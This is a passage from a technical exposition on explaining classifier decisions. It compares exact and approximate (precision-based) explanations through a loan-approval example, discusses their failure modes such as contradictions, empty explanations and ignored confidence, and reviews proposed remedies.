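Coherence can also fail when a method allows no exceptions but checks its explanations only against a sample. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no such method can always return an explanation, leave out unnecessary features and avoid contradictions. A sample of four applicants shows why:

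| Applicant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | approve |
| B | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| C | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| D | 1 | 2 | approve |

The only minimal explanation for A is "feature 1 is 0", because B has the same value of feature 2 but gets a refusal. The only one for C is "feature 2 is 1", because D has the same value of feature 1 but gets an approval. Someone outside the sample with feature 1 equal to 0 and feature 2 equal to 1 would match both explanations, one for an approval and the other for a refusal. So an estimated precision of 1 doesn't rule out contradictions either. Amgoud and her co-authors show that sample-based methods can avoid contradictions if they are allowed to keep some features that the sample doesn't require.

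### Common decisions can have empty explanations

If at least a fraction T of all inputs belong to a class, the empty set is an acceptable explanation for every input in that class.

Suppose the bank drops its income requirement and refuses only people from district 0. The classifier then approves 38 of the 40 possible applicants, or 95%. At T = 0.95, a deletion pass removes both features for every approved applicant, so their explanations are empty and they learn nothing about the decision. Approved applicants would get the same empty explanation if the bank refused a different district.

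Cooper and Amgoud consider empty explanations uninformative and want an explanation method never to return one. Exact explanations are never empty unless the classifier gives every input the same class.

An explanation can also be nearly uninformative without being empty. If a class fills 94% of the space, a set of features only has to raise precision by one percentage point to pass at T = 0.95. A long explanation doesn't mean that the class is rare, either. In the ten-feature example, a deletion pass kept every feature even though the empty set had a precision of 0.99.

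One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the base rate, by requiring the chosen features to remove, say, 90% of the error of the empty set:

error(S) ≤ 0.1 × error(∅)

In the original example, the empty set has an error of 0.525 for approved applicants, so the limit is 0.0525, and {1}, the income alone, still passes with an error of 0.05. If the bank refuses only district 0, the empty set's error is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The income alone then fails, and the applicant's explanation becomes "lives in district 5", which is exact.

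This remedy brings T close to 1 for common decisions, so explanations may become almost as long as exact ones. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because such a small permitted error requires a small tolerance.

### Precision ignores confidence

Many classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a cut-off. Precision depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls, so it can't distinguish a probability just above the cut-off from one of 0.99, as Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*. A doctor would want to know the difference when the prediction is cancer.

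Exact explanations have the same limitation. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, tested boosted trees, which add up the scores of many decision trees, on four datasets. For each explanation, a solver searched all the matching inputs for the least confident prediction. These are their averages for 100 instances of the positive class per dataset:

| Dataset | Confidence for the instance | Lowest confidence, exact explanation | Features | Lowest confidence, stricter explanation | Features |
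|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

On *Spambase*, the classifier's average confidence on the explained instances was 92%, but the explanations also covered inputs on which its confidence was barely above 50%. Such an explanation guarantees the class but not high confidence in it.

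The last two columns show the remedy that Chagas and colleagues propose. Their program drops a feature only if the lowest score among the matching inputs stays at or above a chosen level, here 75% of the instance's own score. This condition is monotone, so a single pass returns a subset-minimal set. The resulting explanations have up to six more features on average. But for 1% to 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class, they found an equally long explanation that guaranteed more confidence.

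This remedy doesn't work for explanations that allow exceptions. Every exception is on the wrong side of the cut-off, so a single one brings the lowest confidence in the predicted class below 50%. Wang and colleagues instead choose the features that give the highest *expected prediction*, which is the classifier's probability averaged over the possible values of the free features.

A high average also guarantees some precision. Suppose the cut-off is t and no matching input has a probability above u. Inputs that keep the decision contribute at most u to the average, and the others contribute less than t. Therefore:

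precision > (expected prediction − t) ÷ (u − t)

With t = 0.5 and u = 1, an expected prediction of 0.9 guarantees a precision above 0.8. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.95 requires an expected prediction of 0.975.

### The case for approximate explanations

In a loan example by Koriche and his co-authors, an exact explanation might need six conditions, including the applicant's citizenship, account age and length of employment. An approximate one might need only two, a high enough income and a low enough debt-to-income ratio, with an error of 2%. The applicant can easily read the shorter explanation and can see from the error how often it fails.

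The main advantage over heuristic explanations is knowing the precision. "Income is high enough" fits both approved and declined applications, as some heuristic explanations do, so lowering the threshold gives up part of what makes formal explanations attractive. But this explanation fits 19 approvals for every refusal, and anyone with access to the classifier can confirm that by trying all 20 districts. LIME and SHAP scores don't come with a comparable figure. Anchors reports a precision, but the measured value can be much lower, as in the decision-tree experiments.

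This is a good argument for approximate explanations as long as readers take the precision to mean only what it measures. The 2% in the loan example could be scattered among all kinds of applicants, or the classifier could be refusing every non-citizen. The short explanation omits citizenship, among other conditions, so an applicant can't tell which is true.

### Showing the exceptions

The simplest remedy is to report some exceptions along with the precision. For the applicant from district 5, the explanation could read: "Income is high enough, and 95% of possible applicants with a high enough income are approved. An exception is an applicant from district 0 with such an income."

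Finding exceptions usually takes little extra work. If 5% of the matching inputs are exceptions, 59 random samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A program that estimates precision from 1,337 samples per test would draw about 67 exceptions to {1}, all of them from district 0. It only has to store them as well as count them.

The program can then explain an exception too. When an applicant from district 0 is refused despite a high enough income, the exact explanation is "lives in district 0", which identifies the whole group.

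Listing exceptions works less well when they have many different causes. With 50 features, a reader may find no pattern in ten exceptions, or may see one that is there by chance. The list may also miss a small group if larger groups account for most of the exceptions.

### Counting only realistic inputs

Another remedy is to measure precision under the distribution of real inputs. Wang and colleagues learn this distribution from data as a *probabilistic circuit*, a model built so that certain probabilities are fast to compute. They can then fix the chosen features and draw realistic values for the others. In a test on census data with 11 features, the shortest exact explanations had 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95.

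In our example, if 40% of the applicants with a high enough income live in district 0, the precision of {1} falls to 0.6 and the program keeps the district in the explanation. But the method depends on an accurate model of the data, and someone has to update it when the applicants change. Computing precision exactly is also NP-hard, even if the classifier and the distribution are both naive Bayes models, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from samples.

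Measuring precision on real data can make small groups even easier to overlook. If district 0 accounts for only 2% of these applicants, the precision of {1} rises to 0.98, and the explanation passes more easily than under the uniform count. If a bank always refuses applicants from a district, and few people there apply as a result, an explanation that hides the refusals would get a higher precision.

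Some combinations of features are impossible, such as being over 40 but not over 30. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, only require an explanation to hold for possible inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, for example, the explanation "A and not B" shrinks to "A". They prove that every ordinary exact explanation contains one that takes the constraints into account, so explanations can become shorter without allowing exceptions among possible inputs.

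This approach treats constraints as absolute. "Income is high enough" becomes an exact explanation if applications from district 0 are impossible, but not if they are only rare. Someone also has to write down the constraints correctly, because wrongly declaring an input impossible can hide a real exception.

Constraints can also produce explanations that don't mention the feature the classifier uses. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that looks only at the last of n yes/no features, with a constraint that makes this feature "yes" exactly when at least n/2 of the others are "yes". With 20 features, the threshold is ten of the first 19. If every feature of an instance is "yes", any ten of the first 19 form a minimal explanation, so there are 92,378 minimal explanations that omit feature 20.

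To avoid this, they keep an explanation only if no other one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In this example, only feature 20 remains. But checking this condition is harder in general than checking whether an explanation is exact, and checking it on a sample instead brings back the risk of contradictions.

### Keeping the exact explanation

A program can also give the exact explanation next to the short one. Our applicant would see "income is high enough" with a precision of 95%, followed by "income is high enough and the applicant lives in district 5" with a precision of 100%. Comparing the two shows that the district can still change the decision for some applicants whose income is high enough.

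If an abductive explanation contains a feature that the short one omits, the classifier's decision must depend on that feature for some inputs, because removing it from the abductive explanation would break sufficiency. A program that starts its deletion pass from an abductive explanation has already computed both versions, so it can show the longer one without further computation.

The exact explanation may be too long to read, as with the random forests for *ionosphere*. The program could then show the short explanation first and list the omitted features separately. A feature missing from both could still matter, because an instance can have several abductive explanations and the program shows only one. For large neural networks, the program may not be able to compute an exact explanation.
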